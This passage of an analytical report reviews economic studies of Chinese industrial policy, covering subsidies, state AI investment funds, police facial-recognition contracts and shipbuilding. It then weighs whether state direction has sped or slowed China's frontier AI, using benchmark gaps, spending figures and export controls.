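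The findings may apply better to specialised software. A company whose software checks permits for 50 districts could learn from thousands of corrections by experienced clerks, which few private customers could offer. The guidelines encourage offices to train specialised models on expert knowledge for law enforcement and market supervision. If suppliers can reuse those models elsewhere, government work might help them as police video helped facial-recognition companies, but nobody appears to have tested this.

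### What surveillance costs the people under it

Both studies use software products to measure the benefits to companies, but neither measures the harm to the people in the videos. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that surveillance can violate privacy and civil liberties, and that judging the policy would require measuring this harm. People who walk past a street camera have not agreed to help train a commercial product, cannot easily avoid it, and get no share of the revenue.

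Errors are another drawback. If a city's cameras compared a million faces a day with a watch list and wrongly matched one in 10,000, the police would have 100 innocent people to investigate daily. The police may question or detain people they misidentify, which is more serious than the sale a shop might lose by making the same mistake.

The system can do even more harm when it works as intended. The unrest measured in *AI-tocracy* includes demonstrations, hunger strikes and demands for material aid or a change of policy. When facial recognition prevents such events, local officials face less unrest, but residents lose one of the few ways they have to press a grievance. The paper's count of police purchases is incomplete because its main analysis leaves out contracts with provincial governments, which signed almost 40 percent of the police AI contracts in Xinjiang, a region under especially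 intense surveillance.

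## What studies of Chinese subsidies have measured

Facial-recognition companies produced more software after winning data-rich police contracts, but a count of software products cannot show whether China as a whole gained. Researchers would also need to know how the companies would have done without the state, and what happened to others that lost customers, staff or capital to them. Because nobody can observe what would have happened without state involvement, each study has to estimate it, and the results depend heavily on the method used.

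### Firms that would have succeeded anyway

Suppose a city gives grants to the 20 most promising of 100 robot start-ups. Three years later, 15 of the 20 (75 percent) are still in business, compared with 40 of the other 80 (50 percent). But if officials judged well, the 20 might have done just as well without the money. Economists call this selection bias. Selection bias can also make a useful policy look harmful. If a government mostly rescues failing companies, the recipients will do worse than average even when the money helps them.

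In two studies of Innofund, a state innovation fund for small and medium-sized technology companies, the measured effects depended heavily on the method. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) describes both. Guo, Guo and Jiang matched recipients with similar companies and found that the fund raised patenting, exports and sales of new products. Wang, Li and Furman used the fund's internal records to compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off for a grant, which should have been about equally good. They found no effect on survival, patenting or venture funding. Matching can only adjust for differences that researchers can see, and the fund's staff may have known more about the applicants.

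### A gain for one firm and a loss for the economy

Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. If two factories have the same machines and the same number of workers but one produces 10 percent more, its total factor productivity is 10 percent higher. The cause could be better technology, better management or fewer idle hours.

A country's productivity can fall even if every firm works as well as before, because capital or labour goes where it produces less than it would elsewhere. This is called misallocation. Suppose firms A and B each have 50 workers and the same equipment per worker. A worker produces goods worth 300,000 yuan a year at A and 200,000 at B. The city subsidises B, which then hires ten of A's workers and buys the equipment they used.

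| | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 15 million yuan | 12 million yuan |
| Firm B | 10 million yuan | 12 million yuan |
| Total | 25 million yuan | 24 million yuan |

The two firms together now produce 4 percent less with the same 100 workers and equipment, so their combined total factor productivity has fallen by 4 percent. It would have risen if the city had helped A expand instead. The subsidy would still look like a success in a study of B alone, because B's output has risen by 20 percent and its market share from 40 to 50 percent.

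Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) estimated these losses for the whole economy in *Industrial Policy in China*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They used listed companies' accounts and the land registry to estimate that cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land cost about 4 percent of GDP a year. They then used a broader sample of firms and a structural model, a set of equations for how firms behave under different policies, to estimate that misallocation caused by industrial policy lowers China's total factor productivity by about 1.2 percent.

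Adding the two percentages would be wrong. The 4 percent is mostly money that moves from the state to companies, which can still spend it. The 1.2 percent is output that the country never produces, worth about 1.7 trillion yuan a year in an economy of roughly 140 trillion. The policies also misallocate resources in opposite ways, since subsidies tend to cause overproduction, while trade and regulatory barriers limit production.

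The main weakness of the 1.2 percent figure is that it depends on the model correctly predicting what firms would do under other policies. It also covers only misallocation, so it leaves out the benefit when a subsidised company invents something that others copy. This omission matters more for AI than for cement, and AI is only a small part of the economy the paper covers.

### Whether state funds find promising AI companies

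In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied AI investment directly by combining two investment databases with company registration records for 2000 to 2023. State funds put nearly three-quarters of their money into other funds rather than companies, so the researchers traced it through up to four layers of ownership. They found that state funds had invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies.

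The measure of a company's promise was how much software it had produced before the investment. Companies chosen by private funds had produced about three times as much as those chosen by state funds. After the investment, however, the state-backed companies' software output grew faster than that of the privately backed ones, rising by around 500 percent by the end of 2023.

The growth rates overstate the state funds' success because their companies started with so few products. A company that goes from two products to 12 grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from six to 30 grows by only 400 percent but adds more than twice as many products. Privately backed companies still produced more software in total. State-backed companies did better than companies with no investment, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier differences. That is hard to explain if officials were simply wasting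 the money or giving it to friends. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from choosing good companies and how much from helping them grow after investing.

There is some evidence that local knowledge helps. Companies backed by a state fund from their own region had produced about as much software before the investment as those backed by state funds from elsewhere, but they produced significantly more by 2023. Local governments might have helped them with contracts and cheap offices. But private funds, which cannot hand out government contracts, had a similar or larger advantage in their home regions, so knowing the local companies probably explains part of the difference.

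State funds are also spread more evenly across the country than private ones, which cluster on the richer coast. Beraja and colleagues argue that this fills a gap in private funding, because China restricts where people can move, so not every founder can go to Beijing or Shanghai to look for investors.

Private investors often follow the state. Of the 9,623 companies, 4,115 also received private money, and in about 71 percent of those cases the state invested first. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a state fund had bought shares in the company directly than when the money had come through another fund. The effect was strongest for companies that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues think private investors see a direct purchase as a sign that a company fits the government's plans. Investors might also follow because they expect a company with official connections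 to get favours.

This finding and the view of Boullenois and colleagues that public money crowded out private investors can both be true, because a state investment may attract private money to one company while private investment in the whole market shrinks. State investment also did not always attract private money, since 57 percent of the state-backed AI companies in the study had no recorded private investor. Some of the "private" funds may themselves have been investing state money, since much of their capital now comes from state-owned contributors.

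The biggest weakness for anyone interested in frontier AI is that Beraja and colleagues define AI companies too broadly. They searched companies' registered business descriptions for words such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation", and found 1.4 million AI firms, whereas MIIT counts about 6,600. The sample must therefore consist mostly of ordinary software and automation companies. The data end before the rise of DeepSeek and Moonshot, which state funds backed after they had succeeded. The investment databases may also over-represent well-known, successful deals. Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed to show whether the innovation was worth the money.

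### What cash subsidies did for listed companies

Since 2007, companies on China's stock exchanges have had to disclose the direct subsidies they receive. Branstetter and colleagues used these records to ask whether the money went to productive firms and whether it made them more productive. They covered non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2007 to 2018. Over that period, direct subsidies to listed companies rose from $4 billion to $29 billion a year.

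They began by estimating, separately for each industry, how much a company should sell given its inputs:

log(sales) = α + β × log(workers) + γ × log(assets) + δ × log(materials) + residual

The residual is the company's total factor productivity compared with the rest of its industry. A company with a positive residual sells more than its workers, assets and materials would predict. Branstetter and colleagues then checked whether a company's productivity in one year was related to its subsidies in the next, and whether subsidies over three years were related to later productivity. They compared each company with itself over time.

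Subsidies tended to go to larger and more profitable companies, but also to less productive ones. Companies that received more money had slightly lower productivity afterwards. The researchers used a language model to help sort the subsidies by purpose, and found that neither grants for research nor for better equipment had a significant effect on productivity. Research grants did not even seem to increase research spending. Employment rose a little in the year of a subsidy and appeared to fall back in the next, so some companies may have hired people temporarily to qualify.

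One reason for these poor results may be how companies apply. Managers and consultants in three eastern cities told the researchers that many companies use brokers, who look for any subsidy the company might qualify for and take a percentage. A manager who leaves this to a broker may hardly know what the grant is for, and is unlikely to change the company's plans because of it.

Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis "largely descriptive". Officials may have given money to companies that were already starting to struggle and whose productivity would have fallen anyway. The data cover only listed companies and leave out tax breaks, cheap loans and state investment.

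Applying this method to AI companies would also mismeasure their productivity when some cut prices more than others. The researchers had no prices for individual companies, so they adjusted sales for average prices in each industry. If an AI developer halves its prices and serves twice as many users, its sales stay the same while its use of computing power goes up. It would look less productive unless its rivals cut their prices just as far. The error could be large in an industry with price cuts as steep as DeepSeek's.

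In *Picking ‘winners’ in China*, Howell (2017) compared similar companies with and without subsidies. The study found that subsidies increased innovation in higher-technology industries but reduced companies' economic performance in both higher- and lower-technology industries. A rise in patents or software products is therefore weak evidence that a subsidy has made a company more productive.

### How shipbuilding grew while returns stayed low

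China named shipbuilding a strategic industry in its five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 and soon overtook Japan and South Korea. In *Industrial Policy Implementation*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) asked what the government's support cost and which kinds worked best. They had data on ship prices and on shipyards' output and capital from 1998 to 2014, but none on subsidies. So they modelled how shipyards decide to open, invest, produce and close, and inferred the subsidies from changes in the yards' costs. They then simulated the industry up to 2050 with and without support.

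A study of Chinese shipbuilding estimates that government support between 2006 and 2013 came to 624 billion yuan, nearly half the industry's revenue. The support raised China's share of the world market from about 29 to 42 percent, but 70 percent of the extra output replaced ships that Japanese and South Korean yards would otherwise have built. In the long run, every 100 yuan of subsidy added only 18 yuan to Chinese shipyards' profits.

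The main reason was that support brought in too many weak companies. Between 2006 and 2013, 143 shipyards opened, compared with 64 in the simulation without subsidies. The new yards were generally smaller and less efficient than the old ones, and more likely to be idle. In the slump after 2009, Chinese yards would have produced 19 percent more per unit of capital if the government had never subsidised them. The policy still gave China more ships and a larger market share.

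Barwick and colleagues also simulated other versions of the policy:

| What they varied | Extra profit per 100 yuan of subsidy |
|---|---|
| Type of subsidy, used alone | Investment: 74; production: 50; opening new yards: 32 |
| All three types together | 18 |
| Timing | In a boom: 38; in a slump: 70 |
| Recipients after 2013 | All yards: 37; the 56 most profitable: 71 |
| Duration | Permanent: 47; temporary: 55; temporary and only for productive yards: 75 |

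The actual policy was almost the opposite of what these figures support. About 69 percent of the money went to opening new yards, and 90 percent of the total was spent during the boom. From 2013 the government concentrated support on an approved list of companies, which improved the returns. But only 31 of the 56 listed companies studied were among the 56 most profitable in the researchers' model, and the list favoured state-owned enterprises.

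The study's main weakness is that it infers the subsidies instead of observing them. If some investors opened shipyards because they were too optimistic during the boom, the model could count their optimism as government support. The 18 percent return also leaves out most of the benefits to others. More ships made freight cheaper, which the study roughly estimates raised China's trade by 5 percent, but it does not calculate how much better off that made the country.

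### Counting policies instead of money

Cash payments are only part of Chinese industrial policy. Fiscal subsidies appear in 41 percent of the roughly 770,000 industrial policy documents that Fang and colleagues identified, and governments usually combine several kinds of support. A study that measures only cash may therefore attribute the effects of cheap land to the grant that came with it.

Fang and colleagues matched the documents with records of individual companies. Their summary of the study describes a positive but short-lived link between being in a targeted industry and productivity, but in the paper itself they call the link "rather mixed and tenuous". The more cautious description seems justified. The link is faint even though cities, especially rich ones, tend to choose industries in which they already have an advantage, and companies in those industries might be expected to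 do well with or without the policy.

They also measured how far cities in the same province choose the same industries. On their scale, two cities that each support four industries and have three in common would score 0.75 out of 1. The average score has risen over time. Cities with higher scores do more of their trade within their own boundaries, which could mean that they protect local companies from competitors in neighbouring cities. If so, a good robot maker may lose sales in the next city to a weaker local one, and the country suffers the same kind of loss as in the two-firm example.

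Companies in cities that copy other cities' policies have lower revenues, profits and productivity, according to SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a Stanford University research brief on the same study. Those cities are also less likely to support research or adapt policies to local conditions. Cities with weak economies may be more inclined to copy, so this does not prove that copying causes the poor results. Governments may also have paid much less than they promised in policy documents.

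### AI policies as a research tool

Some recent studies use local AI policies to estimate how AI affects the companies that adopt it. Well-managed companies may be quicker to buy AI, so a simple comparison with other companies could exaggerate its benefits. To avoid this, *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) counts the AI policies in force in each company's province the year before. It then uses only the part of the company's AI investment that these policies predict, much as the study of police purchases used weather to predict unrest. It covers 1,343 relevant policies from 2016 to 2022. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) applies the same approach to start-ups, with 3,231 provincial policies from 2011 to 2020.

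Both studies assume that companies often did not expect the incentives, and the method works only if the policies affect companies' results solely through AI. Neither assumption is very safe in China. Companies can read the signals from Beijing that provinces tend to follow, and a province that promotes AI may also offer tax breaks, land and cheap loans that help companies whether or not they use AI. Even a reliable estimate of AI's benefits would not show that the policies were worth their cost, because some companies would have adopted AI without them.

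Subsidies also give companies a reason to exaggerate. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026) studies Chinese companies that overstate their AI work and how an AI policy affected their borrowing costs. In 2021 the policy overlapped with another state programme that gave certified technology companies cheaper loans. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers reran their analysis without the companies certified that year.

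Exaggeration can also distort research on state investment. Beraja and colleagues identified AI companies from the descriptions that businesses had registered for themselves, and a company hoping for state money would have good reason to include "artificial intelligence" in its description.

### How AI differs from shipbuilding

The 18 percent return on shipbuilding subsidies is not a reliable guide to the return on AI subsidies. Barwick and colleagues found no sign that shipyards' costs fell with experience or that shipyards learned from each other, probably because most of them built ordinary ships with mature technology. AI developers learn a great deal from each other. A founder of Zhipu and the founder of Moonshot both worked on Wu Dao, and DeepSeek publishes software that its rivals can use. A subsidy that loses money at one AI company could therefore still benefit the country.

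The costs also differ, because a shipyard pays for steel and labour every time it builds a ship, whereas a developer can copy a finished model almost for free. Duplication is therefore more wasteful for AI models in one respect, since 100 companies training similar models each pay most of the cost again. Humanoid robots are closer to ships because each one costs money to build. The finding that subsidies for new companies bring in weak producers therefore applies more directly to China's 150 or more humanoid makers than to its model developers, although robot makers still have much more to learn than shipyards did.

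Misallocation may be a bigger danger in frontier AI than it was in shipbuilding. Shipyards used less than 1.5 percent of China's steel, so they could expand without leaving other industries short. Advanced AI chips are scarce, and in the short run, when a subsidised company gets a chip, another company often goes without. If the subsidised company uses the chip less well than the other would have, the country loses output, as it did when firm B hired firm A's workers.

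The results on timing probably apply to computing subsidies. During booms, shipyards were already close to full capacity and could expand only at high cost. Computing vouchers face a similar problem in the 2026 chip shortage, when much of the money may go into higher rents. They could have done more in 2024 and early 2025, when many data centres were partly empty.

Better evidence on AI companies may come from stock market disclosures. Moore Threads and Unitree now trade in Shanghai and must disclose their direct subsidies. Researchers could soon repeat the work of Branstetter and colleagues for makers of AI chips and robots, though not yet for DeepSeek, which is still unlisted.

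## Does state direction speed up or slow down frontier AI?

None of these studies covers the companies that build China's best models, so any judgment about the state's effect on frontier AI has to rely on release dates, test scores, spending figures and argument. The answer also depends on whether China today is compared with a China without state support, a China that gave the same support to different companies and projects, or the United States.

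A Chinese laboratory's lag behind an American rival does not by itself show whether state support helped or hurt it. Suppose the laboratory will finish its next model in 12 months, four months after the rival finishes an equally good one. Without state support it might have needed 15 months, and with the same support better distributed it might have needed ten. The state's policy would then have sped the laboratory up by three months compared with no support, but slowed it by two compared with a better policy.

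State support has probably saved China's laboratories some time, mainly by training researchers, and would probably have saved more if it had been better distributed. The gap with the United States seems to result more from shortages of chips and money than from Chinese policy, although Beijing has made both somewhat scarcer.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers measure the gap in months by how long after an American model a Chinese model reaches the same score. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of capability, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 144.6 in December 2025, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3 from April of that year, though the margins of error overlap.

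More recent estimates are lower. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found an average lag of four months between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones. This does not compare countries directly, but Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarised reporting by The Information that in October DeepSeek's own researchers put the gap with the United States at about three to six months. In December, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) cited another index on which Moonshot's newest model had taken about three months to match an American one.

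| Measure | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, open-weight and closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek researchers' estimate | October 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and one American model | December 2026 | 93 days |

The gap therefore seems to have narrowed by a few months, although no single measure covers the whole period. The 93-day figure is the least informative, because the American model that Kimi matched may not have been the best one.

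Gaps in test scores have moved more erratically. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall at an average of 10 to 15 percent over the year to mid-2026, then 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (孙, 2026), a report in the state-owned China Daily that may use the same series, put it at around 3 percent by October. But Stanford University's AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7 percent in the spring, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

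A gap expressed as a percentage depends heavily on the test's scale. On Epoch's index, open-weight models lag by four months, or eight points, which is about 5 percent of the 150 that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored. If Epoch added 100 points to every score, the same lag would be about 3 percent, even though the models' abilities would not have changed.

The size of a lead can also change within weeks. On 26 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the widely used index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind. New American releases are the most likely explanation, since a finished model does not get worse.

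The gap also varies by task. DeepSeek ranked second in the world on Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity test in October. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, its own results showed K3 beating Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Moonshot chose the tests, so K3's true position was probably a little weaker. All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models.

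### What the companies spend

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion over the whole year, an average of about $163 billion a quarter. Trivium China's figure for the largest American cloud companies is $760 billion, or $190 billion a quarter. The planned American spending was roughly eight to ten times the Chinese companies' investment.

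The Chinese total leaves out ByteDance. If ByteDance spent $10 billion in the quarter, which is only a guess, the ratio would fall to about six. Chinese companies also pay less for buildings, but more for the computing power inside them.

The difference in start-up finance is smaller. Stanford's 2026 report put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion. Beijing's figures imply about 300 billion yuan, or $44 billion, for all of China in the first half of 2026. At an annual rate, that is a little under a third of the American total, even though the Chinese figure includes state money. The ratio is rough because the definitions differ and the periods may too, but capital is clearly scarcer in China.

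### The case that the state speeds up progress

Frontier developers need electricity, money, customers, researchers and chips. The argument for state direction is that the Chinese government provides each of these sooner or more reliably than markets would, so laboratories build better models sooner. *Full Stack: China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI*, a 2025 RAND study by Chan, Smith and colleagues, expects Chinese policy to accelerate progress, particularly through research, talent, subsidised computing and applications. The study accepts that the policy wastes some money, according to the summary in RAND's *AI Race* (2025). The case for state support is stronger for some of these needs than for others.

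China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and in four years it has built the equivalent of the American power system, according to Chan. AI laboratories therefore rarely have to wait for a power station to be built, and local governments can supply sites quickly.

The best reply is that Chinese laboratories already had enough electricity. China's AI chips probably draw only a few gigawatts. A draw of 3.5 gigawatts would be about 3 percent of the output of the power plants China built in 2025, even if those plants averaged only a fifth of their maximum. Plentiful power will help more if Chinese chip production grows as planned. It could also matter if American data centres run short of power, since the International Energy Agency expects their electricity use to more than double between 2024 and 2030.

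State funds kept investing in Chinese technology through downturns, when foreign and private investors pulled out. Research teams are hard to rebuild once they break up, so a year without funding could set a laboratory back by much more than a year.

DeepSeek and Moonshot, the two best-known laboratories, are weak examples of state funding speeding up AI, because state funds invested in them after they had succeeded. Zhipu is a better example. Investors from three cities put money into it in March 2025, and by June 2026 its GLM-5.2 model had reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model programs with little help. Zhipu also had private shareholders and listed in Hong Kong during those 15 months, so the cities deserve only part of the credit. State funds were also partly replacing private investors who had left because of Beijing's campaign against technology companies.

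**Guaranteed demand.** Government offices and state-owned enterprises can buy a product before private customers trust it. Boullenois and colleagues see Beijing's shift towards creating demand as a large increase in its willingness to pay to bring new technologies to market. They say public procurement and orders from state-owned enterprises now support technologies that the state once treated only as research subjects.

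This kind of demand can keep a robot maker in business, but it helps a frontier laboratory much less. Most offices need a reliable model for handling documents and complaints, and a year-old open-weight model may be good enough. The leading developers already have more users than their chips can comfortably serve. Another large customer would bring in revenue but also take up chips that could be training the next model.

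The training of researchers seems to be the best argument that state direction speeds up frontier AI, because universities and state laboratories trained people before companies knew they would need them. Chan notes that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Chinese researchers have also published methods that make models more efficient. DeepSeek developed a way to save computing power by having a model ignore most earlier text when writing each new token, and Zhipu later adopted it. Moonshot built a different design that lets a model work with up to a million tokens at much lower cost.

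Training people helps only if they stay in the field and in the country. After the US issued its November rule on rented chips, a researcher at a leading Chinese technology company told The Information that many colleagues were thinking of giving up training AI models altogether. Some of China's researchers also received part of their training in the United States. Still, China probably could not have come within months of the frontier on so few chips without a very large number of skilled engineers.

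A laboratory with domestic chips can carry on if sanctions cut off American ones. American chips stopped arriving in November 2026, and Alibaba said it would train its next model on chips made in China, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

China does not yet have nearly enough of those chips. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The top of that range fits Huawei's plan for 750,000 of its 950PR chips, which would match about 167,000 B300s on 8-bit speed. Even at the top of the range, American output would be about 43 times as large. The domestic supply chain is therefore valuable mainly as insurance against losing foreign chips, and China has long paid for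 it even though it still can't make up for that loss.

### The case that the state slows progress down

Critics can accept most of this and still argue that state direction does harm. Frontier training needs many good chips in one place and companies with enough profit to take risks. They say state direction scatters the chips and reduces the profits. Boullenois and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about China's industrial policy as a whole, which they call an "industrial policy of everything". They argue that it brings short-term gains but becomes less effective as the state supports more sectors, and that state influence over finance sends capital to less productive uses.

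Local governments spread chips across many small data centres that cannot train a frontier model, and some of that capacity sits idle. Because China is short of chips, this looks like the most obvious way the state has slowed the country's AI laboratories.

Much of China's idle data-centre capacity has old chips or none, so moving those chips to Hangzhou would not have given DeepSeek another large cluster. Kendra Schaefer's examples in the DigiChina forum help show what the central government can fix. It can take control of where new data centres go and push state-owned enterprises to share large cloud platforms instead of buying their own servers. These measures would leave fewer good chips underused, but would not increase the number of advanced chips China can make or import.

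Beijing's limits on Nvidia imports are easier to link to frontier training, because a laboratory could use an H200 in Hong Kong right away. If the national capacity of 2,592 EFLOPS refers to 16-bit calculations, the 80,000 chips implied by Nvidia's revenue would have added about 3 percent, and the reported stock of 600,000 would have added 23 percent. These chips could have gone to the leading developers, so the effect on frontier work would have been larger than either percentage suggests.

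The rules almost certainly slowed frontier training in 2026, because Chinese factories could not make enough chips to replace the lost imports. Supporters of the rules reply that imports delay the switch to domestic chips, which is a reasonable argument about the 2030s.

When cities and funds back the same industry, companies make similar products and cut prices until few of them earn much. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that Chinese industrial policy builds real capacity but holds down the value of individual companies. A low valuation makes research more expensive to fund. If a company worth 100 billion yuan sells 10 billion yuan of new shares, its existing owners give up 9 percent of the company. If it were worth 400 billion, they would give up only 2.4 percent to raise the same amount.

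The best Chinese laboratories seem to have escaped this problem. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan in October 2026 on terms that left its founder in control. Crowding also had unplanned benefits. The 2023 rush included DeepSeek, and the price war gave every developer a reason to make models cheaper to run.

Founders and investors may hold back if the state can block a sale or stop a listing overnight. Singer and Sheehan find that leaders tighten control when they believe China is technologically strong and its economy is healthy, and favour growth when they feel behind. If that cycle continues, success at the frontier could bring back stricter rules. The gap in October 2026 was small enough for leaders to feel confident, but the chip restrictions in November probably had the opposite effect.

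Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that regulation slows products for the public but is unlikely to hold back frontier research. The release record supports that view, though it cannot show how many founders left China or chose another industry because they feared the state.

The evidence from Chinese company heads is mixed. According to Feith, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named access to advanced chips as the main limit on their plans. Washington's controls and Beijing's import limits both restrict that access. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng avoided outside investors for years, then accepted about 28.5 billion yuan from state investors in a single round. He evidently expected the benefits of the state's money and connections to outweigh the risks.

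Beijing may also be willing to accept some delay at the frontier. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care less about being first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task, than about using AI throughout the economy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has long held that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it widely. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) takes the same view and describes the competition as a "diffusion marathon". On that view, it makes sense to send chips to factories and offices even if AI laboratories have to wait for theirs. However, CSIS doubts that China has an advantage in diffusion, and without one China could be giving up progress at the frontier for very little.

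### Whether export controls and scarce capital explain the gap

A rival explanation is that Chinese laboratories are behind because American export controls deny them the best chips and because they have less money, and that Chinese state direction has little to do with it. If this is right, their progress should slow when the United States tightens the controls, even if Chinese policy does not change.

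On 19 November 2026, Washington restricted rented chips, two days after Nvidia announced a halt to its Chinese sales. The same month, Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. EconoTimes reported that Zhipu also delayed a model because of the restrictions. Moonshot dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Chinese policy changed much less over those weeks, so the delays are good evidence that American controls matter.

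They are imperfect evidence, because a company that is late for other reasons has a convenient excuse in a month like that. American developers had also begun to block distillation much more aggressively in September. DeepSeek's researchers estimated that the gap could grow to nine months if they lost this method completely. That estimate concerns distillation alone, so the nine months cannot all be attributed to chip controls.

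The gap narrowed through most of 2026 even though controls had been in force since 2022. This counts less against the rival explanation than it seems to, because Chinese companies found ways around the controls. A researcher cited by EconoTimes divided China's domestic AI computing capacity into three roughly equal parts: Chinese chips, legally imported chips and smuggled chips, with the smuggled share especially uncertain. Chinese companies also rented chips abroad, in addition to this domestic capacity. Moonshot got most of its Nvidia computing power that way, and those rented chips were vital to training Kimi K3.

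Lennart Heim, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), explains that a country under export controls can still produce an excellent model because the controls affect a whole industry more than a single training run. A company with 50,000 good chips could put 40,000 of them into one run and match a run by a rival with 200,000. The rival would still have 160,000 chips for experiments and customers, while the first company would have only 10,000. Most of this disadvantage would not appear in the two models' test scores, which would be equal.

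By a rough calculation, smaller budgets account for more of Chinese companies' shortage of computing power than higher prices do. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tentatively estimates that sanctions make computing power about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. It also cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. With the same budget as the Americans, they could have bought 1 ÷ 1.6, or about 63 percent as much computing power. With a quarter of the budget, they could buy about 16 percent as much.

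This calculation understates the effect of export controls, because companies also spend less when they cannot buy good chips. As far as anyone can tell, the controls and scarce capital explain most of the gap, but Chinese policy contributed to the shortages of both chips and capital. Beijing restricted imports of chips that Washington was willing to license, and its treatment of technology companies helped drive away private capital.

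French companies can buy Nvidia's best chips, and no French ministry pressed them to use Huawei's. Yet Mistral's Medium 3 scored 134.9 on Epoch's index in May 2025, below the 139.4 of a Qwen model that Alibaba had released a week or so earlier. Free access to chips is not enough to reach the frontier. China has many more engineers than France, several very large internet companies, a huge home market and an active state, so the comparison cannot show which of these made the difference. It does make it harder to believe that state direction has greatly slowed Chinese AI.

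The gap may soon widen whatever Beijing does. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, expects it to grow over the next two years as American companies install more powerful Nvidia chips. Sun thinks independent laboratories such as Moonshot and Zhipu will suffer most, and that DeepSeek is better placed because it has already used Huawei's chips for some of its work. In the longer term, Chan thinks the controls may speed up the Chinese chip industry, even while they slow down Chinese models, by forcing the country's laboratories and chipmakers to work together.

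### Pooling chips in one national project

Beijing could respond to the shortage of chips by taking them from competing companies and putting them into a single laboratory. The AI Futures Project notes that the United States has about five times as much computing power as China, but that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. A Chinese project that pooled the country's chips could therefore trail an American rival by much less than a factor of five.

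If the computing power behind leading models grows fourfold a year, a laboratory that doubles its chips reaches that level of computing power six months sooner than it otherwise would. Merging two equally equipped companies could therefore, in theory, close the whole gap that DeepSeek's researchers described.

That estimate is almost certainly too generous. On the same assumption, America's fivefold advantage in computing power should have put China about 14 months behind, but the actual gap was three to six months. Efficient methods, distillation and chips rented abroad explain some of the difference, as does the division of American chips among rivals. Computing power is only one of the things that determine how good a model is. Washington could also respond by pooling American chips, which would restore its fivefold advantage.

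Even merging all of China's AI computing into one project might not produce the world's best-equipped laboratory. EconoTimes cites an estimate that the United States supplies about 70 percent of global AI computing and China 10 percent. If one American company controlled a fifth of the American total, it would have 14 percent of the world's AI computing, more than all of China. A Chinese project that used all the country's capacity would also leave none for chatbots, factory systems or the AI services that fund the companies' research.

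The chips would also be difficult to combine, because some are made by Nvidia and others by Huawei, and they are spread across hundreds of buildings. Officials could move the best Nvidia servers to a single site, but a large share of these may have been smuggled, and their owners would have good reason not to declare them. Computing power rented abroad would be even harder to pool, because the American government would be even less likely to license chips for a project run by the Chinese state.

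Combining China's frontier labs into a single project might do the most harm by reducing the number of ideas tried. The Foundation for American Innovation's *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes China's system as central direction combined with rivalry between provinces, and a single project would end that rivalry at the frontier. DeepSeek and Moonshot developed different ways to reduce the computation needed to process long texts. A single project short of chips would probably have chosen one of them early, before anyone knew which worked better. It would also have chosen early which organization should lead, and in 2023 few officials would have considered High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek.

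China has some experience of building large models with state backing. Few people used Wu Dao 2.0, one such model, but Yang Zhilin, who worked on it, later started Moonshot. This is a better argument for public projects that train people and then let them leave to compete than for keeping everyone in one organisation.

Beijing could pool the chips without merging the laboratories, so each would keep its own researchers and methods. MIIT's plan already includes clusters of 100,000 or more accelerators, and several companies could take turns on one. But if six laboratories had equal turns, each would get the full cluster for two months a year and then wait ten months, longer than the current gap with the United States. If they divided a 100,000-chip cluster instead, each would have about 17,000 chips, which is more than DeepSeek began with but far too few to match the largest American training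 runs.
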